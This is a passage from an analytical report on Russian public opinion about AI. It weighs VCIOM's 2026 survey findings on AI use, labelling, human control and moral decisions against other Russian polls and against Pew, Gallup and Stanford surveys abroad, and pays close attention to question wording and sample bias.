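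This probably matters less for the 64% than for the moral-decision question. Most internet users have tried a neural network and can judge from experience whether it helps them. But few have seen AI make a serious moral decision, so they rely on what they have read or seen in films.

### How much does wording matter?

A comfortable middle answer attracts people who don't have a firm view. In a May 2026 VCIOM survey about food, reported by Smak and colleagues, 17% said they followed a healthy diet, about a quarter said they didn't, and 58% said they tried but did not always succeed. The AI answer "Only in some areas of life" is similarly easy to choose because it lets respondents avoid sounding reckless or backward.

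VCIOM could test this by replacing the middle answer with "in most areas" and "in a few areas" for a random half of its sample. The new answers might split the 67% into two groups with quite different views. They might also draw people away from "everywhere" and "nowhere", so the shares for those answers depend on the wording too.

Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, which pollsters call agreement bias or acquiescence. It could have raised both the 77% for labels and the 82% for the adviser role if VCIOM put these questions as statements to accept or reject. Suppose 10% of respondents agree with everything. Genuine support for the adviser role among the others would then be

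(82 − 10)/90 = 80%

so the majority would hardly shrink. To bring it down to 50%, as many as 64% of all respondents would have to agree with everything, which is hard to believe. Agreement bias might account for a few points, but not for either majority. Putting the opposite statement to half the sample, for example that AI should make some decisions by itself, would show how many people accept both.

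Abstract terms such as "ethical and moral norms" are a more serious problem because they affect what an answer means, not just how many people give it. The moral-decision question also requires people to predict what technology will be able to do, which most have no way of doing. VCIOM could improve the question by using a concrete case, such as whether AI will ever be able to decide fairly which of two patients gets a donated kidney, but the answer would apply only to that kind of decision.

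The labelling question is more concrete, though it covers products, images and decisions at once. Questions about behaviour are the easiest to answer, since people usually know whether they have used a chatbot in the past year, but they may forget occasional use or not realise that a neural network wrote a search engine's summary.

### Which July results are most exposed to error?

The table below ranks the results by how easily a plausible error could overturn the conclusion in the first column, starting with the hardest to overturn. A figure can therefore be several points off and still rank near the top.

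| Conclusion | Main weakness | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most Russians consider labels necessary (77%) | Covers three kinds of AI output at once | Large majority in three surveys |
| 2. Use of neural networks grew among internet users (73% to 78%) | Panel members may have changed their habits sooner than others | Concrete behaviour and a change well beyond chance |
| 3. Most want AI only as an adviser (82%) | Agreement bias; unclear whether it covers all decisions | Very large majority, but uncertain scope |
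| 4. Few want AI everywhere (19%) | The middle answer may attract people from both extremes | Far from a majority and stable since 2023 |
| 5. Most internet users expect to benefit personally (64%) | Panel members may be unusually keen on technology | A moderate bias could remove the majority |
| 6. 78% of internet users used a neural network | The same panel problem, applied directly to technology use | The true level could be much lower |
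| 7. Two thirds want limited use (67%) | The middle answer fits almost any view | The share may be right, but its meaning is vague |
| 8. A third think AI will never make moral decisions (34%) | Abstract wording and a difficult forecast | A different definition could change the result greatly |

The growth in the use of neural networks is much more trustworthy than the 78% figure because both surveys seem to have used the same kind of panel. If panel members are 10 points more likely than other internet users to try a chatbot, both levels are too high, but subtracting one from the other removes most of the error.

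## Do other Russian surveys find the same?

Other surveys agree with VCIOM's findings on human control and on the growth of AI use. They don't establish whether most Russians expect to benefit from AI, because the share with a favourable view ranges from about 40% to more than 80%, depending on the question. No other survey discussed here included a question about whether AI will ever make moral decisions.

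Most of the recent surveys come from banks and internet companies, several of which sell AI services. Some of these companies questioned only visitors to their own websites.

### Why did Sber find over 80% support?

On 24 July 2026, three days before VCIOM published its ethics survey, Sber released the results of six years of monitoring by its neuroscience laboratory. More than 80% of respondents supported further development of AI. According to *Sber's Neuroscience Laboratory* (V Gorode N, 2026), a report on a Nizhny Novgorod news site, the laboratory surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 2019, 2022 and 2025. The newest answers were thus at least half a year old when Sber released them. All respondents were aged 18 to 55, lived in cities of more than 100,000 people, and actively used smartphones and the internet but did not work in IT.

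The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap between Sber's figure and VCIOM's 64%, because people can support AI's development without expecting to benefit personally. In VCIOM's survey, 17% gave neither of the two reported answers (more good or more harm). Many of them would presumably say they support AI if asked, since they have no particular reason to object. Adding the 17% to the 64% gives 81%, close to Sber's result. The match may be a coincidence, but it means both surveys could have found the same opinions.

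Sber's choice of respondents matters too, because it left out older people and everyone in villages and small towns. Suppose that Sber's base covers a third of VCIOM's internet users and that 80% of this third expect to benefit personally. For the total to be 64%, the share among the other two thirds would have to be

(64 − 80/3) / (2/3) = 56%

or 24 points lower. A recent survey found a smaller gap between age groups. The recruitment site SuperJob found in June 2026 that 55% of people under 35 were not afraid of AI, against 39% of those aged 45 and over, as Orlova (2026), in *Neural networks are getting scarier*, reports for Pyaty Kanal. This suggests that the choice of respondents doesn't explain the whole difference, but FOM found a wider age gap in 2023, so it may explain a good part of it.

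Sber also has a product to sell, and a headline about 80% support is good publicity for it. Yet the same study contains results that no marketing department would have ordered:

| Where respondents accept AI | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Online shops | 63% |
| Mobile operators | 47% |
| Banks | 38% |
| Government services | 38% |
| Medicine | 35% |
| Insurance | 22% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Surgery | 10% |

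Online shopping is the only industry on the list where a majority accepts AI, so supporting the development of AI evidently doesn't mean accepting its use in most industries. The share who would rather deal with a person than a chatbot rose from 61% in 2019 to 69% in 2025. Respondents also rated AI on 14 pairs of opposites, such as controllable and uncontrollable. By 2025 they saw it as useful and progressive, but less transparent and less controllable than before.

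### Less favourable results

Sber and Rambler&Co found less optimism than VCIOM when they surveyed internet users in November 2026. They asked how neural networks would affect everyday life over the next five years, and 43% of respondents expected life to become harder. A little over a quarter thought AI would make some everyday tasks more convenient, and 13% hoped for bigger improvements, according to V Gorode N's *80% of Russians think AI should advise people, not decide for them* (2026). About 40% were therefore positive, compared with 64% in VCIOM's survey.

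Both results could be true, since someone may expect new programs to learn and more convincing fraud to make life harder, and still think the benefits will be greater. Respondents also came to the survey through Rambler&Co's websites, so they may differ from VCIOM's panel. Even so, it seems that a change of wording can turn a clear majority of optimists into a minority.

FOM found opinion evenly divided in April 2023, when it asked 1,500 adults in 53 regions about the rapid spread of neural networks. According to Interfax's *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023), 33% considered it bad for humanity, 29% good and 14% both, while 24% were undecided. Among people aged 18 to 30, 52% thought it good. These results are a poor check on the 64%, because FOM asked about humanity rather than the respondent, and did so three years earlier. The Levada Center's March 2025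 survey measured use of AI rather than approval of it.

VTB's survey of February 2026 is more recent, though it didn't measure approval either. The bank questioned 1,500 adults in cities with more than 100,000 people. www1.ru's *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI* reports that about half felt AI services had affected their memory, attention or thinking, 32% for the better and 17% for the worse. The rest noticed no effect or could not say. As in VCIOM's survey, those who noticed an effect on themselves were mostly positive. Almost 70% of respondents would accept a humanoid robot at home for cleaning and cooking.

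#### Are Russians becoming more afraid?

Orlova's headline says that they are, but SuperJob's figures hardly support it. The share of respondents who were not afraid of AI fell from 55% to 49% in a year, while the share who found it hard to say rose by 5 points to 38%. If everyone else was afraid, fear went from

100 − 55 − 33 = 12%

to 13%. With 3,000 respondents, chance could easily produce that difference. People had become less sure of their attitude, which is a different finding.

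Fear of a specific danger can be much more common. In an online survey of 1,800 adults on 3–6 November 2026, 60% considered the fear of losing control of AI justified and 31% thought it exaggerated. The popular science site Naked Science published the results. *Russia takes fright at losing control of artificial intelligence* (Grafskaya, 2026) reports that the share who considered the fear justified rose from 49% among people under 30 to 68% among those over 60. People can consider a fear justified without feeling it, which may be why this figure is so far above SuperJob's.

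Estimates of how many people worry about their jobs vary almost as widely. The AI company MWS AI found 9%, according to iXBT.com's *Russians fear dependence on AI most of all* (2026). The film site Kino Mail and the streaming service Start found 15%. VTB found that 25% feared their employer would replace them with AI within five to ten years. In a 2024 study by HSE and ROMIR, 34.5% worried that technology could replace them or someone close to them at work.

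Much of this range probably comes from the question format. HSE and ROMIR had people rate each danger separately, so respondents could say they worried about all of them. The four fears that Kino Mail and Start published add up to 92%, which suggests that each person picked one main fear. Someone who picked false information may also worry about work. MWS AI, which benefits if people think AI is no threat to their jobs, published the lowest figure, but the question format could explain that without any bias.

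### Do other surveys find that people want the final say?

They do, although no two of them asked the same question:

| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCIOM, July 2026 | 1,600 adults, by telephone | Decisions, possibly only on life and health | 82% want a person to decide |
| Sber and Rambler&Co, November 2026 | Over 2,000 visitors to Rambler&Co sites | Important matters such as medicine or finance | 80% want AI to help but not decide |
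| Kino Mail and Start, November 2026 | Nearly 6,000 people | AI running a city | 77% against, even if AI did it better |
| Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail, October 2026 | Over 2,700 visitors to Nauka Mail | AI answering personal messages by itself | Under 1% in favour |
| HSE, August 2021 | 2,007 adults in 43 regions | Final decisions on civil issues | 85% want a person to decide |

The 80% figure comes from Sber, which ran the survey with Rambler&Co on 13–18 November, shortly before its AI Journey conference. CNews notes that Sberbank's representatives supplied the results. Headlines reported the figure as "80% of Russians", although it covered only the visitors surveyed.

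A year earlier, the same two companies surveyed 130,000 internet users. TASS reports that 75% treated AI's recommendations as advice that could be wrong. The respondents were visitors to Rambler&Co's sites who chose to take part, so the sample's size doesn't make it representative. The two surveys also don't show a rise from 75% to 80%, because the earlier question was about how people treat AI's advice and the later one was about what AI should be allowed to do.

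Kino Mail and Start add something that VCIOM's published totals cannot show. Life.ru's *They use it but don't trust it* (2026) reports that 52% of their respondents thought a neural network could sometimes make a more objective decision than a person in a disputed case. Since 77% would not let AI run a city, at least

77 + 52 − 100 = 29%

held both views. For these people, better judgement is not enough to earn AI the authority to govern. That fits the large group in VCIOM's ethics survey who want a person to decide without ruling out that AI could learn to do it morally.

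Life.ru writes that in the same survey, 25% would refuse to let an algorithm choose their partner, 24% would refuse for important life decisions, 21% for health and 18% for personal finances. Each respondent probably named only the one area where they would trust AI least, so the first figure likely doesn't mean that three quarters of Russians would let an algorithm choose their partner.

In a study by the social network Odnoklassniki and the science portal Nauka Mail, the largest group of respondents, 47%, wanted people to write personal messages without any AI. Another 34% accepted AI for correcting or improving a message, and 10% would send a message written by AI after checking it. *Russians rate their level of trust in AI* (Surikova, 2026), a Lenta.ru article, uses the phrase "helper under human control", which can overstate Russians' acceptance of AI. Respondents who reject AI as a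 decision-maker may not want it as an adviser either, at least when writing to a friend.

In the same study, about 60% wanted a notice on photographs that AI had created or substantially changed: 47% in every case, and 14% only if the picture looked like a real photograph. VCIOM's figure for labelling is higher, at 77%, but it covers products and decisions as well as images, and the published results show no option for labelling only some of them.

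### Do individuals change their minds?

Most of these surveys can't show that, but HSE and ROMIR went back to many of the same people. Their first report, *Information Technologies as Perceived by Russians* (HSE and ROMIR, 2024), describes an online survey of 2,500 people aged 18 to 65 from ROMIR's standing panel, all with fairly advanced computer skills. ROMIR reached 81.2% of the earlier respondents in the second wave. The share of AI users had grown from 27.3% to 39.2%, and the share of regular users from 7.7% to 17.3%.

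New respondents alone could hardly have caused this. Suppose the two waves were equally large and nobody among the 81.2% had started or stopped using AI. The remaining 18.8% would then have had to include

(39.2 − 0.812 × 27.3) / 0.188 = 91%

AI users, which is not credible when the average was below 40%. Many of the same people must have taken up AI between the waves. The rise also matches VCIOM's finding that use is growing.

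The evidence on attitudes is weaker. The share who were not worried about technology spreading into everyday life rose from 39.5% to 42.6%. By the same calculation, new respondents could account for the whole rise if 56% of them were unworried, which is possible. The question was also about technology in general, though ROMIR observes that people now often treat "AI" as a synonym for technology.

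ROMIR's president, Andrey Milekhin, says practical experience "radically changes" how people see AI's capabilities. As an example, he says more respondents had become convinced from their own experience that AI is worse than people at creative work and at coming up with new ideas. In the first wave, 58.1% already thought so about creative work and 42.1% about new ideas. ROMIR's summary gives only totals, so it can't show that experience caused the change.

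If Milekhin is right, using AI makes people calmer about it but also less impressed. A SuperJob survey of 3,000 working-age Russians in June 2026 is consistent with this. CNews's *Attitudes to AI technologies* (2026) reports that respondents thought AI could do 28% of their work tasks on average, down from 31% a year earlier. The share who thought it could do none of them rose from 18% to 24%. This disappointment might help explain why VCIOM's 64% did not change while use kept growing.

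### Whose interests matter more?

Sber sells AI, so it has a more direct interest in the answers to questions about AI than the state has through VCIOM. Sber even promoted its own event in its November survey. When respondents were asked how they would like to improve their AI skills, one option was specialised conferences "such as AI Journey", and 12% chose it.

The message that AI should advise and not decide also suits Sber, which sells a chatbot. It reassures customers and leaves them responsible for what they do with the advice. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, made much the same point when he presented the laboratory's results, saying that a person sets AI's task, supervises the work and interprets the result. Publishing the 80% figure therefore did not go against Sber's interest, though publishing the finding that 43% expect a harder life might have.

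The Russian state promotes AI and controls both Sber and VTB, so agreement between these banks' surveys and VCIOM's is not independent confirmation. HSE is also a state university. The Levada Center is independent of both the state and the AI industry, but its March 2025 figure covers only AI use.

The surveys differ more clearly in method than in ownership. VCIOM draws telephone numbers at random, while any visitor to Rambler&Co or Nauka Mail could take part in their surveys. So VCIOM's figure deserves more weight where it differs from a company survey's by a few points.

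### Which of VCIOM's findings do others repeat?

| VCIOM's finding | Support from other surveys |
|---|---|
| 82% want AI only as an adviser | Strong: large majorities for human control on several different subjects |
| Use of neural networks is growing | Strong: ROMIR found it among largely the same people |
| 77% want labels | Partial: about 60% for photographs |
| 67% want AI only in some areas | Partial: acceptance varies greatly by industry in Sber's study |
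| 64% expect personal benefit | Mixed: from about 40% to over 80% on related questions |
| 34% think AI will never make moral decisions | None |
| 41% think nobody should own AI-made works | None |

Other recent surveys lend some support to VCIOM's figures for the level of AI use, but not for its growth. Among Kino Mail and Start's respondents, 50% used AI at least several times a week and 63% at least once a month. VCIOM's June figures imply that 45% of internet users use AI weekly and 63% monthly. CNews's *Russians are not ready to pay for AI-based educational products* (2026) reports that 50% of citizens use AI regularly. These surveys may all overrepresent people who are often online, so their agreement is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

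Sber's results by industry make it plausible that most people want AI only in some areas, but they can't confirm VCIOM's figure of 67%.

The moral-decision result has the least outside support. The nearest comparison is the 52% who think AI may sometimes decide more objectively than a person, but objectivity is much narrower than morality, since a judge can apply a cruel law objectively. Until another pollster asks a random sample a similar question, the 34% will rest on a single survey question.

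## Are Russians more favourable to AI than people in other countries?

Russians seem to be less worried about AI than Americans, but they aren't especially enthusiastic about it. In VCIOM's comparison survey of May 2026, 25% of Russians were mainly worried about AI, half the American share, and slightly fewer were mainly excited. Russians differ less from people in other countries, because Americans are among the most worried in the world.

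### What did the comparison survey find?

VCIOM repeated questions from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans, which Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. The Russian figures below come from VCIOM's release and press reports, and the American ones from Pew.

| Answer | Russians | Americans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 25% | 50% | −25 |
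| Equally concerned and excited | 47% | 38% | +9 |
| More excited than concerned | 21% | 10% | +11 |
| AI's benefits for society are high | 41% | 25% | +16 |
| AI's risks for society are high | 52% | 57% | −5 |
| Concerned that people will lose skills | 78% | 82% | −4 |
| AI should have no role in governing the country | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| No role in advising people about faith | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| No role in judging whether two people could fall in love | 77% | 66% | +11 |
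| No role in choosing jurors | 38% | 47% | −9 |
| A big role in detecting financial crime | 61% | 35% | +26 |

VCIOM's title, which describes AI as worrying Americans and inspiring Russians, is more accurate about the Americans. Nearly half of the Russians had mixed feelings, and more Russians rated AI's risks as high than rated its benefits as high. These results are compatible with the finding that 64% of internet users expect to benefit personally.

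Russians and Americans differ more about AI's benefits than about its risks. The share who see high benefits differs by 16 points, and the share who see high risks by 5. But according to www1.ru's *Love, Faith, and Power*, only 15% of Russians called the risks "very high", compared with 25% of Americans.

The concern about skills is that people will become worse at doing things on their own. Pew's 82% consists of 51% who were extremely or very concerned and 31% who were somewhat concerned. www1.ru reports only that 78% of Russians "see this risk", so it is unclear whether VCIOM combined its answers in the same way.

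#### Similar limits, different enthusiasm

Russians and Americans largely agree on where AI doesn't belong. They reject it about equally often in government and religion, but Russians reject it more often than Americans do in love. Ksenia Demina, a VCIOM expert, told www1.ru that people are stricter about AI where they expect sincerity and personal involvement, and more relaxed where they see it as a reliable technical tool. Her explanation fits love and religion better than government, where people may care more about who holds power than about sincerity.

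Russians stand out in their support for using AI in technical work. TASS's *Russians more optimistic about artificial intelligence than Americans, poll shows* reports that 61% of them want AI to play a "significant role" in detecting financial crime, against 35% of Americans. However, www1.ru writes only that 61% would entrust AI with this task. If that figure included people who want AI to play only a small role, Russians would be less open to it than Americans, 70% of whom want it to play at least a small role. TASS's reading is more likely, because the 35% it uses for comparison is Pew's figure for a big role.

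VCIOM also asked how people would react if they learned that AI had produced something. According to Prime, 68% of Russians and 71% of Americans would think less of a politician whose speech was written by AI, and 44% of Russians and 45% of Americans would think less of a medical treatment plan produced by AI. The two countries differed clearly only on news articles, where 45% of Russians and 56% of Americans would react badly.

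Pew's survey also allows a rough comparison with the July ethics survey. 76% of Americans considered it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text, and almost the same share of Russians, 77%, consider labels necessary. The questions differ, because someone may want to know where a picture comes from without wanting a label on every product. Still, there is no sign that Russians are more relaxed about undisclosed AI.

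### Can the two surveys be compared?

They are similar enough to show that Russians were less worried, but not to measure the gap exactly.

| | VCIOM | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 9–10 May 2026 | 9–15 June 2025 |
| People questioned | 1,600 | 5,023 |
| Base | Internet users (18 and over) | All adults |
| Recruitment to the panel | Random telephone numbers | Mainly random home addresses |
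| Mode | Online | 4,842 online, 181 by telephone |
| Margin of error | 2.5 points by the simple formula | 1.6 points, as stated by Pew |

The main result, a 25-point gap in worry, is too large to be chance. The standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the gap is about 19 standard errors. The 5-point difference on risks is about 3.5 standard errors, which is also unlikely to be chance alone, but a small difference in translation could account for it. The one-point difference on government could easily be chance.

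#### Who are the "internet users"?

VCIOM describes both the Russian and American respondents as internet users, but nearly all the American figures are those Pew published for all adults. VCIOM seems to have changed the label without recalculating the results. Argumenty Nedeli's *Russians fear artificial intelligence less than Americans* (2026) gives the share of Americans with mixed feelings as 37%, compared with Pew's 38%. This is the only hint of a recalculation, and it could also be a rounding error.

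It hardly matters which is right. The 181 people whom Pew's interviewers telephoned made up 3.6% of the sample. Even if AI mainly worried all of them, the share among the rest would be

(50 − 3.6) / 0.964 = 48%

before weighting. The missing Russians matter more, because VCIOM left out everyone who is offline. Pew has found in other countries that people who use the internet less often are more likely to be worried. Suppose that 92% of Russian adults are online, the share of households with a connection, and that AI mainly worries everybody else. The figure for all adults would then be

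0.92 × 25 + 8 = 31%

which is still 19 points below the American one.

#### Do the eleven months between the surveys matter?

American opinion of AI changed little between June 2025 and May 2026, although AI developed a great deal. The share of Americans who were mainly worried about it was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. It was 52% in Pew's 2026 results, according to the Russian site APN's *People around the world said what they expect from AI* (2026). Using the 2026 figure instead of the 2025 one widens the gap with Russia from 25 points to 27.

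The share of Americans who were worried rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Russian opinion could change as quickly, so one survey from May 2026 may not describe it for long. The Russian answers look most like the American ones from 2021, when 37% were mainly worried, 45% had mixed feelings and 18% were mainly excited. But even then, Americans were more worried than Russians are now.

#### What did the words mean to respondents?

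Press reports of VCIOM's survey use *bespokoit* for Pew's "concerned" and *voodushevlyaet* for "excited". *Bespokoit* is close to "worries" or "troubles", while Americans can be "concerned" about something without being troubled by it. *Voodushevlyaet* means something like "inspires", which is stronger than "excites". If VCIOM used these words in its questionnaire, both may have pushed Russians towards the middle answer, which more Russians than Americans did choose. That could explain some of the low Russian figure for worry, but not why twice as many Russians as Americans were excited, since a stronger word should have made that answer less popular.

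Respondents may also have understood "AI" differently. Prime reports that 19% of Russians interact with AI almost constantly, compared with 5% of Americans. The gap is much smaller for daily use, which www1.ru puts at about half of Russians and Pew at 46% of Americans. But VCIOM's neural-network survey, conducted a month later with the same kind of panel, implies that only about 45% of Russian internet users use a neural network even once a week. Many people in the comparison survey must therefore have counted other things as AI, perhaps search engines or voice assistants.

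Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness and use of AI vary so much that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another.

The choice of answers matters too. RIA Novosti reports a CNN poll from September 2026 in which three quarters of Americans felt fear and concern about AI rather than hope and excitement, far more than Pew's 52%. CNN seems to have offered no middle answer. If so, and if opinion had not changed in the meantime, about 60% of Americans with mixed feelings chose worry when they had to decide:

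(75 − 52) / 38 = 0.61

If Russians with mixed feelings leaned the same way, the worried share in Russia would be

25 + 0.61 × 47 = 54%

Russians may well lean differently, but the example shows that a majority of them could also say they are worried if a question offered only two answers. Americans would still be more worried.

#### Do the panels differ?

Both organisations use standing panels that they recruited at random, and most of the people they invite do not end up taking part. Pew reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, which accounts for people who refused to join the panel or later left it. Low participation therefore weakens the American figures as well as the Russian ones.

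VCIOM's panel could still be unusually keen on technology. Suppose that its members are 10 points less likely to be worried and 10 points more likely to be excited than other internet users, and that nobody offline is excited. The Russian shares for all adults would then be

Worried: 0.92 × 35 + 8 = 40%

Excited: 0.92 × 11 = 10%

The share of Russians who are worried would still be 10 points below the American share, but the difference in excitement would disappear. So the evidence that Russians are less worried about AI is stronger than the evidence that they are more excited about it.

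VCIOM's panel was no more willing than Americans to accept AI in government, religion and love, whereas a panel of technology enthusiasts should have been more willing in these areas too. This counts against a large pro-AI bias in the panel but doesn't rule one out, because Russians in general may be more opposed to AI in these areas than the panel is.

### How do Russians compare with the rest of the world?

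Russians are probably somewhat less worried than people in a typical country, judging by the best available comparison. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), researchers put the same question about concern and excitement to adults in 25 countries. Russia was not one of them. Pew reports medians, meaning the middle value when the countries are ranked by each answer:

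| Answer | Russia (VCIOM, 2026) | Median of 25 countries (Pew, 2025) | United States (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 47% | 42% | 38% |
| More excited | 21% | 16% | 10% |

The share of adults who were mainly worried about AI was 9 points below the median in Russia and 16 points above it in the United States, so American worry accounts for more of the gap between the two countries than Russian calm does. As in the United States, roughly half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly worried. If everyone offline in Russia were also mainly worried, the country would be only 3 points below the median, a difference that translation or the choice of panel could explain.

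Pew widened the survey to 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) found growing concern in some places. APN lists five countries where more people were excited than worried: Israel (29% excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). Russia's 21% would match South Korea's, but more Russians are worried than excited, as in most of the countries Pew surveyed.

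APN gives Pew's results for about twenty countries but does not mention Russia. A Russian news site would be unlikely to leave out a Russian result, so Pew probably did not poll there in 2026 either.

#### Other international surveys

Gallup, another American polling organisation, published much more positive results from 37 countries five days after Pew. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across these countries, though people in Western countries worry a lot. In 34 of the 37, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

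Pew and Gallup asked different questions. They may also have polled in different countries, but that can hardly explain such a large contrast. Pew's respondents were asked to weigh their concern about AI in daily life against their excitement, and people can feel generally positive about AI while still being more concerned than excited. By Gallup's measure, a Russian majority with positive feelings would not be unusual.

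Stanford University's annual AI Index has a closer match for VCIOM's 64%. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 59% of people worldwide thought in 2025 that AI products and services offer more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. VCIOM asked about personal benefit, so the 5-point difference is not evidence that Russians are more optimistic. But the Stanford figure suggests that a majority expecting more good than harm is common. The chapter's full version, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), reports such a majority in most of the 30-plus countries it covers. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans expect less benefit.

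People are often both hopeful and nervous about AI. In Stanford's figures, 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and 52% said the products made them nervous, so at least 11% must have felt both ways (59 + 52 − 100). *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a report by the research company Ipsos, also finds that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal worldwide and that many people feel both. The 47% of Russians with mixed feelings are therefore typical.

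None of these Gallup, Stanford or Ipsos results includes a separate figure for Russia. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries for its 2026 World Poll. If Russia is among them, the poll could provide a Russian figure from the same questionnaire and pollster as the other countries' figures.

### Why might Russians be less worried?

Nobody has established the reason for Russia's position. VCIOM's director, Valery Fedorov, attributes it to confidence about jobs, but there is little evidence for this. Some data support income and familiarity with AI as explanations, but neither accounts for Russia's position well.

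#### Jobs

Fedorov told RIA Novosti in November 2026 that people in the West are afraid of losing their work and income, while practically all Russians believe their knowledge and skills are too unusual for any robot to replace them. He called this belief an illusion and expects fear to grow once they lose it. In June, according to Prime, he had described Russians as "techno-optimists" and predicted that their attitude would last quite a long time. Neither report cites a survey to support his explanation.

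He is right that many people in the West expect AI to destroy jobs. APN reports that 71% of Americans do, along with 61% of people in Britain and 60% in France. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

"Practically all" is an exaggeration for Russians, since a quarter of the city dwellers in VTB's survey feared that AI would replace them. Most Russians may still feel safe in their jobs, but many Americans may too. Pew asked about jobs in the whole country, and a person can easily expect AI to take other people's jobs without fearing for their own.

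Jobs also seem unlikely to be the main reason Americans worry about AI. Pew asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was that AI weakens human abilities and connections (27%), followed by false or unreliable information (18%), loss of control over AI (17%) and crime or other misuse (11%). Russians are almost as concerned as Americans about AI weakening people's skills.

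South Korea is also a problem for Fedorov's explanation, because it shows that a country can evidently expect job losses without being fearful of AI in general. 76% of South Koreans expect AI to destroy jobs, as many as in Australia and more than in the United States. But more South Koreans are excited about AI than worried, while 53% of Australians are mainly worried.

Comparing Russians with each other would be a better test. If Fedorov is right, those who feel irreplaceable at work should be clearly less worried about AI than those who don't. VCIOM could check this by asking the same people about both in one survey.

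#### Income

Pew found that concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern from Gallup, which calls it the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

Russians are poorer on average than Americans or Western Europeans, so their lower level of worry partly fits this pattern. But the World Bank moved Russia into its high-income group in 2024, so Russia would be an exception if the pattern depended on that threshold. South Korea and Israel are richer than Russia, yet more people there are excited about AI than worried. Income may therefore be a proxy for something else, such as job security or media coverage of AI.

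#### Familiarity with AI

More Russians than Americans say they are well informed about AI (59% compared with 47%), and more say they interact with it almost constantly. People often become less afraid of things they know well. Pew found that infrequent internet users worry more about AI, which is consistent with this.

But Americans have become more worried about AI as they have become more familiar with it. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% to 47%, while the share who were mainly worried rose from 38% to 50%. Americans under 30 have heard more about AI than those aged 65 and over, and are more likely to think it will make people worse at thinking creatively (61% against 42%). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) finds that more Americans are using chatbots, but views of AI remain more negative than positive, even among younger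 adults. Attitudes may depend more on what people hear about AI and what it does for them than on how much they hear or how often they use it.

#### State promotion and the media

The Russian state promotes AI, and the media it influences may report more on AI's successes than on its dangers. This would explain why Russians see more benefits in AI than Americans do. It would also explain why Russians reject AI in the same personal and political matters as Americans, since people can judge those by their own sense of what is proper.

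This explanation is conjecture for now. If media coverage were the reason, Russians who get their news mainly from state television should be less worried about AI than others of the same age and education. The published results of the comparison survey don't break down answers by news source, and VCIOM questioned only internet users, which left out many of the people who rely most on television.
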